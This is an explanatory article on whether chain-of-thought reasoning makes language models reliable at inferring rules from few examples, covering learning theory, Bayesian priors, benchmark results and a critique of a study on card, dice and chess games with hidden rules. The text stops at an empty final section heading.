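# Does chain-of-thought reasoning make language models reliable at inferring rules from few examples?

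## What inferring a rule from a few examples requires

Inductive reasoning is the inference of a general rule from particular examples. A child uses it to form the plural of a new word after hearing "cats", "dogs" and "cups", and a scientist uses it to fit a law to measurements. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face the same task when a prompt contains a few inputs paired with their outputs, called demonstrations, and the model must produce the output for a new input. Models can often learn a task from demonstrations alone, with no change to their weights (the numerical settings that training fixes). Researchers call this in-context learning.

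A language model can give its answer immediately, which is called direct answering, or it can first write out its reasoning, which is called a chain of thought. Until 2024, users usually got a chain of thought by asking for step-by-step work or showing the model a worked example. Reasoning models write long chains of thought by default because their developers trained them to, usually with reinforcement learning that rewards attempts ending in a correct answer. OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known reasoning model. These models made large gains in mathematics and programming, but *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests in those fields supply the rules and ask for the consequences. Finding the rule is a different task, and writing out reasoning may not help with it as much.

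### From examples to a rule

Deduction draws what follows from rules that are already given. If the rule is "return the largest item" and the input is the list [4,1], the output has to be 4. He and Chen (2025), in *From Reasoning to Learning*, put the contrast in terms of guarantees: true premises make a deductive conclusion certain, while an inductive conclusion stays open to revision. Ninety-nine white swans in Texas support "all swans are white" until a black one turns up in New York. (He and Chen follow the philosopher Charles Peirce in a narrower usage, where "abduction" is the forming of a hypothesis and "induction" only the testing of it. Most experimenters who work on language models use "induction" for the whole passage from examples to rule, and the wider sense applies from here on.)

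In one puzzle that needs induction, a hidden rule turns a list of numbers into a single number. In the first demonstration, [3,1,2] gives 3. Several candidate rules, called hypotheses, could explain this. The rule could return the first item, the largest item, or the length of the list. In a second demonstration, [1,5] gives 5. This rules out "first item", which would have given 1, and "length", which would have given 2, so only "largest item" remains of the three.

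Demonstrations that fit the rule "largest item" can also fit "largest odd item", which most people would not think to list. More demonstrations do not help if the largest number in each is odd. For example, [2,9,4] gives 9 under both rules, and [7,6] gives 7. Only an input whose largest number is even, such as [4,1], distinguishes the rules, because the first gives 4 and the second gives 1.

| Hypothesis | [3,1,2] | [1,5] | [4,1] |
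|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Length | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Largest item | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Largest odd item | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The name for this situation, in which several different rules fit all the examples equally well, is underdetermination.

Solving such a puzzle through written reasoning takes two steps. The first, rule inference, is finding and stating the rule. The second, rule application, is deducing the output for a new input from the stated rule. A solver can succeed at one step and fail at the other. For example, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 often proposed a good rule and then could not apply it.

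A solver can also use transduction, which means predicting the output for a new input without stating a rule. The technical report *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes transduction and program search as the two broad approaches to ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of puzzles in which a hidden rule changes one coloured grid into another. The choice of approach affects which puzzles a system can solve. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the same architecture on the same problems, some to infer a program that explains the examples and some to predict the output grid directly. The networks that inferred programs did better at exact computation and at combining several concepts, while those that predicted the grid did better at fuzzier perceptual patterns. When a language model answers directly,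 it looks like transduction, but we can't tell from the answer alone whether the network worked out something like a rule on the way.

### How many examples a guarantee takes

Computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data learning needs, puts a number on the difficulty. Suppose that the true rule belongs to a finite set H of candidates, and that the examples arrive at random, each independent of the others, from the same source as the future inputs. The learner picks any rule in H that agrees with every example. Then this many examples are enough:

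m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of examples, |H| is the number of candidate rules, and ln is the natural logarithm. Epsilon (ε) is the acceptable error rate on future inputs. Delta (δ) is the acceptable probability that an unlucky draw of examples leaves the learner with a rule whose error rate exceeds ε.

Schapire and Mittal (2013) prove this in the Princeton lecture notes *COS 511*. A rule counts as bad here if it errs on more than a share ε of inputs. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with all m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, which is no more than |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this last bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

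With 1,000 candidate rules, a tolerated error of 10 per cent (ε = 0.1) and a tolerated risk of 5 per cent (δ = 0.05), the calculation is 10 × (6.91 + 3.00), or about 100 examples. The teaching slides *Computational Learning Theory* get 98.8 for a near-identical case with 973 rules. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the size of H, so a million rules would need only about 170. But puzzles for language models often give only three to ten examples. Any one rule that errs on 10 per cent of inputs has a 73 per cent chance of fitting three random examples and a 35 per cent chance of fitting ten. For 1,000 rules and ten examples, the formula guarantees only that the chosen rule errs on no more than 99 per cent of inputs.

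The formula gives a number of examples that suffices in the worst case, which can be far more than a given puzzle needs. It assumes that the examples are random and that the learner has no preference among the rules that fit them, whereas a puzzle setter picks informative examples. A learner that asks its own yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the remaining candidates, needs only ten questions for 1,000 rules, provided it also tries cases that its current hypothesis says should fail. For some families of rules, such as the string functions in *InductionBench*, a sample of modest (polynomial) size fixes the rule exactly. All of these results assume a known and limited H. When a language model is given an open-ended puzzle, the possible rules include every rule that a sentence or a short program can express, such as "largest item, unless the list contains 1,000", and no finite set of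 examples can exclude all the alternatives.

The number of examples matters in practice too. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) trained a small network of 18 million parameters from scratch on 1,600 new grid puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it got 17.6 per cent of new inputs right. With 24 examples of each, the same design got 77.4 per cent right. This was a higher score than any large reasoning model in their comparison achieved, although those models had seen only three examples per puzzle.

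### Where the rest of the information comes from

People do solve such puzzles from three examples, and so, often, do models. They can because they do not treat all the surviving rules alike. Bayes' rule describes how a preference held in advance combines with evidence:

P(h | X) ∝ P(X | h) × P(h)

P(h) is the prior, the probability a solver gives to hypothesis h before seeing any examples. P(X | h) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing the examples X if h is true. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives the posterior P(h | X).

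Invented priors for the list puzzle might be 0.4 for "first item", 0.3 for "largest item", 0.2 for "length" and 0.1 for "largest odd item". A rule of this kind either yields the right output or does not, so its likelihood is 1 or 0. The first demonstration fits all four rules and leaves their probabilities unchanged. The second eliminates "first item" and "length", leaving "largest item" with 0.75 and "largest odd item" with 0.25. The solver should then bet three to one that [4,1] gives 4. That ratio comes entirely from the prior, and a hundred more lists with odd maximums would not change it.

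In other tasks the examples themselves can favour one of the rules that fit them. The standard case is the number game, a psychology experiment in which a computer program produces numbers between 1 and 100 by a hidden rule and people guess which others it would produce. Given 2, 16 and 4, both "even numbers" and "powers of 2" fit. If the program draws at random from all the numbers its rule allows, the likelihood of n examples under a rule h that fits them is 1/|h|^n, where |h| is how many numbers the rule covers. There are 50 even numbers in the range and seven powers of 2, so one example is about seven times as likely under the narrower rule as under the broader one, and three examples are about 364 times as likely. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, explain that it would be suspicious for a program that allows every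 even number to produce only powers of 2.

Even here the prior matters, most of all when examples are scarce. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) tested o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, on 255 number-game sets and compared its answers with existing data from people. Shown a single number, people generalized both to nearby numbers and to rules such as "multiples of 5", while o1-mini mostly stuck to the number it had seen. With four examples, it came about as close to the Bayesian calculation as people did. Of all the variants of that calculation, the one without a prior fitted o1-mini best and people worst. This is consistent with the single-number result, because on likelihood alone the best explanation of one number is a rule that covers only that number. However, the prompt encouraged bare yes-or-no replies and o1-mini is several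 generations old, so the result illustrates the role of a prior better than it describes current models.

For these puzzles, a good prior is one that matches the puzzle setter's. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, describe a grid puzzle whose intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. The models received the grids as text, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 reasoning model, proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour digit, and deleting the first two. That rule fits every demonstration but gave the wrong grid on the test input. A person rejects it because people rarely care about the numerical order of colours.

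### What written reasoning could add

A chain of thought starts from the same demonstrations as a direct answer, so any advantage has to come from using them better. Writing out a list of hypotheses can bring in candidates that a first guess would miss. Checking each one in writing against every example catches a rule such as "take the first item" that fits the first demonstration but not the second. Some rules also take many steps to apply, such as one that sorts a list, drops the duplicates and adds up every second item. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, so writing down intermediate results lets it do more computation before it answers.

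Listing candidate rules may matter most. The system in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) proposed number-game concepts in English after looking at the examples, and 50 to 100 proposals were enough for a decent match with human judgments. When it drew concepts without looking at the examples, the match was poor, because there are too many possible concepts to find the right ones by chance. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, and found no strong preference for the narrower rule when the models answered directly. The preference began to appear when the prompt demonstrated reasoning about properties of the numbers or listed those properties (64 is even, a perfect square, a power of 2). With the properties listed, GPT-4o came close to the human pattern. Because the prompt supplied much of what the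 models needed to form hypotheses, the experiment shows that having the hypotheses available helps, but not how well a model finds them unaided.

Evidence also suggests that training for deduction carries over only partly to induction. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) tested techniques designed mainly for deductive problems, including reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, and found moderate gains on induction.

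Chain-of-thought reasoning cannot add information that the examples lack. Neither [3,1,2] nor [1,5] has an even number as its largest item, so their outputs don't show how the rule treats such lists. Careful reasoning can reveal that two rules still fit, and a useful chain of thought would report this. If the model answers "largest item" anyway, that choice comes from a prior that was in its weights before the puzzle began.

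### Three ways to score an answer

Experimenters measure success at induction by asking a model to state the rule, reproduce the given examples, or predict outputs for new inputs. Suppose the intended rule is "largest item" but a model infers "largest odd item". It reproduces both examples but fails if a grader compares its stated rule with the answer key. On new inputs, it gets [2,9,4] right and [4,1] wrong, so its score depends on which lists the tester chooses.

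Reproducing the examples is the weakest test, since a table of memorised pairs would pass it. Stating the rule is the most direct test. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, a model is given the record of a game and must describe its hidden rule concisely and without hedging. Someone must then grade the free-text answer, which is fair only if the examples single out the intended rule. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) designed Hero's Journey to meet this condition. In this set of text adventures, a model must infer from earlier episodes which weapon or sequence of steps defeats a guardian.

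Most experiments score predictions of new outputs, which a program can check, but a model can predict the right output without inferring the right rule. In *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o saw five examples of a transformation of three-number lists. It stated the right rule in 41 per cent of cases and predicted the right output in 68 per cent. Models often relied on an example similar to the new input. For instance, a solver that has seen [3,3,7] become [10,10,7] can work out that [3,4,7] becomes [11,11,7] without a rule that covers very different inputs.

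Newer models have not closed this gap. Zheng and colleagues tested six, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, and some succeeded fairly often in tasks whose rule they could hardly state. They succeeded partly by copying, since repeating an item from the demonstrations sometimes works when there are few possible answers. People beat the strongest model by a wider margin at stating the rule than at acting on it, though only seven people took part. Beger and colleagues read the rules given for correct grids. They judged that about 27 per cent of the rules from OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, were wrong or relied on patterns the designers had not intended. For people the figure was about 7 per cent, but roughly another 19 per cent of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify.

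### What "reliable" means

A model that infers rules reliably must get nearly all new inputs right, across different kinds of rule. A good average does not show that it can. Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a small artificial language. When it answered directly, it translated 61.7 per cent of individual commands correctly but did not complete any task without an error.

The same distinction applies to much stronger models in 2026, which are still unreliable. Mondorf and colleagues gave each of their 1,600 puzzles ten test inputs instead of the usual one to three. The best model tested, the open-weight reasoning model Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 63 per cent. It got at least one input right in 93 per cent of puzzles and all ten right in 23 per cent. Its accuracy ranged from 33 per cent on puzzles about counting to 83 per cent on puzzles about the centre of a grid. Flawed puzzles explain little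 of this, because in 69 per cent of all puzzles each test input was solved by at least one model. Random slips don't fit the pattern either. If the model's errors were independent, with the same 63 per cent average, it would get all ten inputs right in only about 1 per cent of puzzles. More likely, it infers the rule in some puzzles and, in many others, finds something that works on only some inputs. The comparison left out the strongest closed models, which may well do better, but showing that would require more than one test input per puzzle.

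## Card, dice and chess games with hidden rules

In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models from 2024 and early 2025 the records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games with partly invented rules, and asked for the rules. In all four games, the four reasoning models did worse on the invented rules than the four non-reasoning models. The gap is large, but several features of the experiment make its cause hard to determine.

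### The games and their rules

Each game mixes normal rules with special ones. In chess, the normal rules are simple moves, such as one square in any direction or the knight's L-shape. The special rules combine two steps or depend on other pieces. Under one special rule, a piece moves any number of squares in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically, for example from b1 to i1 and then to i3. Under another, a piece jumps over the nearest piece in its way and lands the same distance beyond it.

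Each chess game has eight types of piece, four with normal rules and four with special ones. The pool contains six rules of each kind, so there are 15 ways to choose each set of four. Jin and colleagues generated one game for each of the 225 combinations, so each rule occurs in 150 games.

The other games have fewer records. Poker has 100 games of twelve hands each. In some of them, a special rule lets five consecutive primes, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 and a jack (counted as 11), beat three of a kind. Dice and blackjack have 36 games each, and one special rule in both makes a prime total win. Each of their rules occurs in only 18 games, so a single game changes a model's score on that rule by almost six percentage points.

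Each model read the record of one game and described the rule in plain language. GPT-4o then compared the description with the answer key three times, and the majority verdict counted. The models never had to predict a legal move or a winning hand.

### The results

Most models stated more than 90 per cent of the normal rules correctly, but their scores varied more on the special rules. The table shows the chess results for the models whose exact scores Jin and colleagues published, with averages calculated from their figures. It includes two reasoning models, o1 and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which they tested in addition to the original eight.

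| Model | Version | Reasoning model | Straight-then-vertical rule | Average, six special rules | Average, six normal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | No | 57% | 41% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | March 2025 | No | 48% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 19% | 17% | 99% |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 21% | 17% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | May 2025 | Yes | 38% | 17% | 97% |
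| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | January 2025 | Yes | 34% | 14% | 96% |
| Grok-3-mini | 2025 beta | Yes | 21% | 11% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | Yes | 13% | 9% | 99% |

In the paper's main text, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 score 55 to 65 per cent on the straight-then-vertical rule, and their reasoning counterparts score below 25 per cent. The detailed scores support this for OpenAI's models but not for DeepSeek's, where V3 scores 48 per cent and its reasoning counterpart 34 per cent. Across all six special rules, however, both companies' non-reasoning models score higher than their reasoning models. With 150 games per rule, chance cannot explain a difference as large as GPT-4o's lead over o3.

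The reasoning models scored nearly perfectly on normal rules, which shows that they could follow the records. They could also infer some moves that no standard chess piece makes, such as "exactly two squares diagonally". They struggled with rules that combine steps or depend on where other pieces stand.

### Errors in the chains of thought

Two annotators classified failed chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Grok-3-mini to find out what went wrong. The categories are partly based on the paper's mathematical model, in which error first falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer.

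The most common error was forcing arithmetic onto symbols. In a game with the straight-then-vertical rule, one model calculated that b1 and i3 are 7.28 squares apart and concluded that the piece could move anywhere within a distance of about 8. The second most common was overgeneralising, where a model adopted a broad rule after a few moves without checking it, such as "3 or 4 squares in any direction". In other cases, the model invented a rule that the record didn't support, such as a "flexible angular trajectory". In bad decomposition, the model pursued irrelevant questions, such as whether a square's row and column add up to a prime. The last category, stopping badly, covers chains that are too long or too short and conclusions that misstate the reasoning before them.

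| Error | Chess | Poker | Dice | Blackjack | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic forced onto symbols | 1,836 | 211 | 87 | 89 | 2,223 | 50% |
| Overgeneralising | 892 | 69 | 26 | 40 | 1,027 | 23% |
| Invented rule | 585 | 85 | 22 | 38 | 730 | 16% |
| Bad decomposition | 171 | 54 | 9 | 15 | 249 | 6% |
| Stopping badly | 175 | 26 | 7 | 9 | 217 | 5% |

These counts are less precise than they look. The three models' chess scores imply about 2,465 wrongly stated rules, but the annotators' chess labels total 3,659. The paper does not explain the difference, though the labels may cover repeated runs. The two annotators agreed on 90 of 100 outputs in a check that used only the broad categories, which group arithmetic, overgeneralising and invented rules together as "solving errors". The check therefore did not measure how well people can tell these three types of error apart,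 and they make up about 90 per cent of the labels.

The arithmetic label is also questionable because most of the special rules in dice and blackjack are arithmetic. They concern prime totals, odd and even numbers, or a middle card equal to the average of its neighbours. Even in chess, subtracting coordinates is a sensible way to work out how a piece moves. A model that tries the wrong formula therefore hasn't necessarily used numbers where they don't belong.

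There are also no labels for GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o failed on 59 per cent of the special chess rules, and in those failures it may have overgeneralised or invented rules as often as the reasoning models did in theirs. Without that comparison, the labels show how reasoning models fail but not why they fail more.

### Three remedies

Jin and colleagues then tried to fix the reasoning by changing the prompt. To prevent bad decomposition, they used a template to tell the model to list the game's elements, propose candidate rules and check them. To prevent errors in solving, they added what they call worked examples. The printed version describes noticing patterns, following changes and refining a hypothesis, and includes the line "there's no need for math here", which makes it closer to a script for thinking than to a solved game. To prevent overlong reasoning, they limited the output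 to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and told the model to stop once the answer was evident.

The next table shows the average score on the six special chess rules under each condition.

| Model | No remedy | Template | Worked example | 1,000-token limit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 22% | 45% | 30% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 14% | 18% | 36% | 17% | 41% |
| Grok-3-mini | 11% | 14% | 31% | 18% | 30% |
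| QwQ-32B | 9% | 10% | 23% | 14% | 22% |

The template helped little, although it involves listing hypotheses and testing them against the examples, which written reasoning should be good at. The thinking script helped far more. For Grok-3-mini and QwQ-32B, it worked slightly better alone than combined with the other two.

The script may work partly by giving hints. It mentions alternating colours, mirrored types and elements that swap position, and the games include a special rule for each. Hints cannot explain the whole effect, because o3's largest gain, from 5 to 47 per cent, came on a rule the script does not suggest: three squares in one direction, then one down.

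With all three remedies, o3 overtook GPT-4o, and the 32B DeepSeek-R1 overtook DeepSeek-V3. The paper presents this as evidence that well-structured reasoning helps, but it reports no results for GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 with the same prompts, so the comparison is between models that had the remedies and models that did not. With the combined prompt, o3's score on 20 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition also rose from nine correct answers to 13. That suggests the prompt helps with more than hidden rules, but 20 problems is a very small sample.

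### Whether the records determine the rules

If a record fits several rules, a model can reason well and still give an answer that doesn't match the key. The paper describes the chess records as typically 10 to 12 moves long, with each of the eight pieces appearing at least three times. Both cannot be true, since eight pieces moving three times each would take 24 moves. If a "move" means a round in which both sides play, 12 rounds would be just enough, but 10 rounds would give only 20 moves.

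The conference slides by Jin and colleagues include a full record that is longer than either reading allows. It has 26 rounds, or 52 moves, and each of its eight rules seems to govern at least four moves. If the other records are similar, the models had much more evidence than the paper suggests.

More moves do not remove every ambiguity, because the record lists only where each move starts and ends. In one example from the paper, a piece goes from c3 to f4. The answer key's rule is a straight line followed by one diagonal step, which takes the piece along the row to e3 and then diagonally to f4. The model's rule was a straight line followed by one vertical step, which also fits, since the piece could go along the row to f3 and then up to f4. Sideways moves like this one usually could not distinguish the two rules, though a move that began by going up or down the board could. The annotators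 labelled the model's answer as a failure to summarise correct reasoning.

The answer key has a worse problem with the straight-then-vertical rule, the one behind the paper's headline figures. Two pieces in the record on the slides appear to follow this rule, since none of the game's other rules fits them, but four of their seven moves break it as worded. For example, one piece moves from o7 to m0, two columns across and seven rows down, but the written rule would require it to finish exactly two rows away or in its original column. All seven moves fit a different rule: move in a straight line, then two squares at right angles to it. A model that inferred this rule exactly would contradict the key, while a vaguer description might pass. The score for the straight-then-vertical rule may therefore depend on how GPT-4o interpreted the wording, as well as on how well a model inferred the rule.

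Poker has similar ambiguities. In the game that opens the paper, GPT-4o answered that a special pattern, "likely based on prime numbers", can beat three of a kind, which the paper presents as a success. After more than two and a half minutes of reasoning, o3 answered that the hand with more distinct ranks wins, with ties decided by the standard order. Five different primes have more distinct ranks than three of a kind, so o3's rule predicts the same winner. It also correctly predicts that a straight beats three of a kind. To refute it, the record would need a result such as five unrelated cards losing to a pair.

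The prompt made this worse by forbidding the models to express uncertainty. It also asked for a single rule, although each chess game has eight. If two rules still fit the record, a model had no permitted way to report that.

Small errors in the paper's sample entries also raise doubts about the data. The poker entry deals the four of clubs twice and has a pair of threes beating a pair of fours. The blackjack entry counts the ace as 11 and gives a total of 20, but the cards add up to 20 only if the ace counts as 1. These entries may be careless illustrations rather than real game records. Jin and colleagues say their results and code are on a project page, but its text presents figures, a poster and a video and doesn't mention the game records, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the errors are in the data.

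### Whether reasoning caused the gap

All eight models received the same flawed records, so the flaws alone do not explain why the reasoning models did worse. The simplest explanation is that reasoning hurt them, but the original pairs cannot test this because the models in each pair differ in much besides reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, while the DeepSeek-R1 in the main comparison has 32 billion. QwQ-32B was compared with Alibaba's much larger Qwen2.5-Max, and xAI's Grok-3-mini, a small model of a later generation, with Grok-2. A small model may do badly at this task whether or not it reasons.

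The two additional reasoning models make size a less convincing explanation. OpenAI released the tested version of o1 four months after the tested version of GPT-4o, yet o1 trailed by 24 points on the special chess rules. The May 2025 DeepSeek-R1 trailed DeepSeek-V3 by 14 points. If it was the full-size model, which the paper does not specify, this is the best-matched pair in the study. But training a model to reason changes its weights as well as the length of its answers. Training on mathematics problems, for example, could give a model a stronger prior for numerical formulas, which might make it do worse at these games even if it answered directly.

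One experiment kept the weights fixed. Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think step by step about the chess games, and its average on the special rules stayed at about 41 per cent. But they instructed the model to extract the rule first and then explain its reasoning. If GPT-4o followed that order, it answered before it reasoned, so the result is weak evidence on whether reasoning before an answer helps.

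The 1,000-token limit gives better evidence that long reasoning can hurt performance, because it nearly doubled o3's score on the special rules without a change of model. The gain for the 32B DeepSeek-R1 was only three points. The prompt also asked for clear and concise steps, so length was not the only thing that changed. A cleaner test would run the same model with reasoning on and off, as other researchers have done on different tasks.

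GPT-4o graded all the models' rules, including its own, which raises another doubt because a model may be lenient towards its own phrasing. Three people graded 100 rules without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts, and their majority verdict matched GPT-4o's every time. However, o3 had written all 100 rules, so the check cannot show whether GPT-4o favours itself. Favouritism would inflate GPT-4o's lead over o3 and o1, but it would not explain why DeepSeek-V3 beat DeepSeek-R1.

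These results are good evidence that several reasoning models from early 2025 were worse at stating these particular rules, as scored by this judge, but much weaker evidence that writing out reasoning made them worse. The study also has only 19 special rules, six of them in chess, and a different set could give a different gap.

### Later versions and newer models

The first version of the paper, from May 2025, was titled *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. The published version softened this to say that reasoning "sometimes hurts more than helps". The games, the error counts and the main conclusions stayed the same. The published version added the human check on the judge, the two extra reasoning models, the step-by-step test of GPT-4o, the annotators' agreement rates and the exact scores for each remedy. These additions address some obvious objections,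 but the original claim of 55 to 65 per cent remains in the text beside a table that contradicts it.

As of December 2026, there appear to be no independent replications of the paper and no results on these games from any model newer than the May 2025 DeepSeek-R1. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science* (Louapre, 2026) is the closest newer study using a card game. It tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on Eleusis. In Eleusis, the model chooses which cards to play and learns from the response, so its score also depends on how well it experiments.

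A model that states a rule badly may still act on it well. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, a set of text adventures by Zheng and colleagues, how well models stated the rule correlated only weakly with how often they succeeded on multi-step tasks (0.36, which could be due to chance). The reasoning models that misdescribed the chess rules might also have predicted many of the next moves correctly, but they were not tested on this.

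## A mathematical model of when longer reasoning adds error

A 1,000-token limit nearly doubled o3's score on the special chess rules. Jin and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, in which a chain of thought reduces error up to some best length and adds error after that. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that experiments often find accuracy rising and then falling as chains get longer. But Jin and colleagues' proof of this pattern is wrong, and in the simplest case their own equations rule the pattern out. Later theories do produce it, each by a different mechanism.

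### A belief that moves in steps

The equations treat the language model's current answer as a point in space, called its belief m, and the correct answer as another point, y*. At each step, the language model asks itself a sub-question and answers it, which produces some evidence g:

gₖ = αₖ(y* − mₖ₋₁) + εₖ

Here k is the step number, and y* − mₖ₋₁ is the direction and distance from the old belief to the truth. α measures how well the step addresses the right question. At 1 the evidence points straight at the truth, at 0 it is irrelevant, and below 0 it points away. For a chess piece that moves in a straight line and then sideways, asking whether its row and column numbers add up to a prime has an α near 0. ε is random noise in the answer to the sub-question, such as a miscounted square, with mean zero and variance σ².

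The belief then moves by a fraction of the evidence:

mₖ = mₖ₋₁ + γₖgₖ

Gamma (γ), between 0 and 1, sets how far a step moves the belief. A large γ corrects a bad first guess quickly but also lets in more noise. Writing e for the error m − y*, the two equations combine into one:

eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ

Each step multiplies the old error by 1 − γα and adds new noise. If γ and α are both 0.5, a step removes a quarter of the old error. The algebra actually gives a plus sign before the noise, but this makes no difference because the noise is symmetric.

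The annotators' labels for the failed game transcripts come from these quantities. Bad decomposition means a low or negative α, solving errors mean noise, and bad stopping means taking the wrong number of steps.

### The claim that a best length exists

Jin and colleagues split the expected squared error after N steps into three parts:

E(N) = A(N) + V(N) + Δ(N)

A is what remains of the initial squared error, b₀. V is the accumulated noise. Δ is the additional error caused by α varying from step to step. According to their theorem, E(N) falls until a single best length N* and then rises, so a graph of error against length is U-shaped. The argument is that A shrinks with every step while V grows without limit. The theorem assumes that α is positive on average, that the values of γ sum to infinity, and that Δ never decreases.

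V does not grow without limit, because each step shrinks the noise from earlier steps along with the rest of the earlier error. The proof leaves this out by treating a series of negative terms as positive. A remark in the same appendix gives V a finite limit when γ is constant. The mistake is in both the first version, *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, and the published one.

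### Checking the constant case

Suppose that the belief has one dimension and that γ and α are the same at every step. Let c = (1 − γα)². New noise is independent of the old error, so each step multiplies the expected squared error by c and adds γ²σ². After N steps this gives:

E(N) = S + cᴺ(b₀ − S), where S = γ²σ²/(1 − c)

When c is below 1, cᴺ shrinks steadily towards zero as N grows, so the error moves from b₀ towards S without reversing direction. The table gives an example with γ = 0.5, σ² = 1 and b₀ = 4.

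| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 4 | 2.50 | 1.66 | 1.18 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| α = 0 | 4 | 4.25 | 4.50 | 4.75 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 6.50 |
| α = −0.5 | 4 | 6.50 | 10.41 | 16.51 | 26.05 | 40.95 | 385.05 |

With α = 0.5, the error falls towards S, which is about 0.57. With irrelevant questions it grows by 0.25 a step, and with misleading ones it grows exponentially, so the error is not U-shaped in any row.

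The appendix also has a formula for the best length in this case, ln(b₀/S) divided by 2|ln(1 − γα)|. For the first row it gives 3.4, which rounds up to four steps, yet a fifth step still lowers the error from 0.91 to 0.76. The formula actually gives the point at which the remainder of the initial error has shrunk to the size of S. Steps after that reduce the error only a little, but they don't increase it.

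Reasoning can still hurt in the constant case if the first guess is very good, as it could be in an easy puzzle. If b₀ were 0.25 instead of 4, the error would rise from 0.25 towards 0.57 as the chain grew, so the best length would be zero, which means answering directly.

The theorem still fails if γ varies between steps. If γ is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on, all the conditions on γ hold and the error falls towards zero. Jin and colleagues compare their update to stochastic approximation, a classical method that uses shrinking steps to reduce error this way.

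### The term that is supposed to bend the curve

Under Jin and colleagues' equations, Δ can decrease, although they assume that it never does. Suppose that half of all steps, at random, address exactly the right question (α = 1) and the other half an irrelevant one (α = 0), so that the average α is still 0.5. With γ = 0.5, a good step multiplies the squared error by 0.25 and an irrelevant one leaves it unchanged, so the average factor is 0.625 instead of 0.5625. The expected total error then falls at every step, from 4 to 2.75, 1.97, 1.48 and eventually 0.67. Subtracting the first row of the table gives Δ, which rises to 0.31 after two steps and then falls to about 0.10.

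Even a Δ that never decreases would not guarantee a U-shape, since Δ = 0 meets that condition and leads back to the constant case. The U-shape needs a penalty that keeps growing with length. For example, adding 0.1 per step to the first row puts the minimum at five steps, but this assumes what the theorem was meant to prove.

Longer reasoning could add error for reasons outside the equations. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the errors of long chains to the limited capacity of attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier text. A language model might also run out of useful questions. If α dropped from 0.5 to 0 after four steps, the error would reach 0.91 and then climb by 0.25 a step. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that α has the same distribution at every step.

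A third possibility is a repeated mistake, which makes the noise average 0.5 instead of zero. The belief then moves towards a wrong answer and may pass close to the right one on the way. If it starts two units from the right answer, on the side opposite the wrong one, and the other numbers stay the same, the squared error falls from 4 to 0.52 after four steps and then rises towards 1.57. A repeated mistake matches the failed transcripts better than random noise does, since Jin and colleagues report that solving errors often followed patterns, such as forcing arithmetic onto symbols.

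Two of the paper's other results do hold in the constant case. As long as α is positive, raising it always lowers the error. Choosing γ involves a trade-off. With γ = 0.1, the error eventually settles at 0.10 instead of 0.57, but it is still 1.50 after ten steps. The benefit of the token limit was measured, so it doesn't depend on the theorem, but the theorem cannot explain it.

### Beliefs that move and rules that don't

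No rule lies a quarter of the way from "first item" to "largest item", so a guess at a rule cannot move partway to the truth as a point can. A more charitable reading is that m lists the probabilities of the candidate rules, which can change gradually. But one counterexample should cut a rule's probability to zero at once, and the update can do that only if the evidence is perfect.

Underdetermination is a bigger problem for the mathematical model, in which every step with a positive α adds evidence that points, on average, towards the true answer. With shrinking steps, a long enough chain would therefore always find the true rule, however few examples the prompt contains. But a real chain of thought can draw only on the prompt and the language model's prior, which may not be enough to identify the rule.

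### An exact calculation for linear regression

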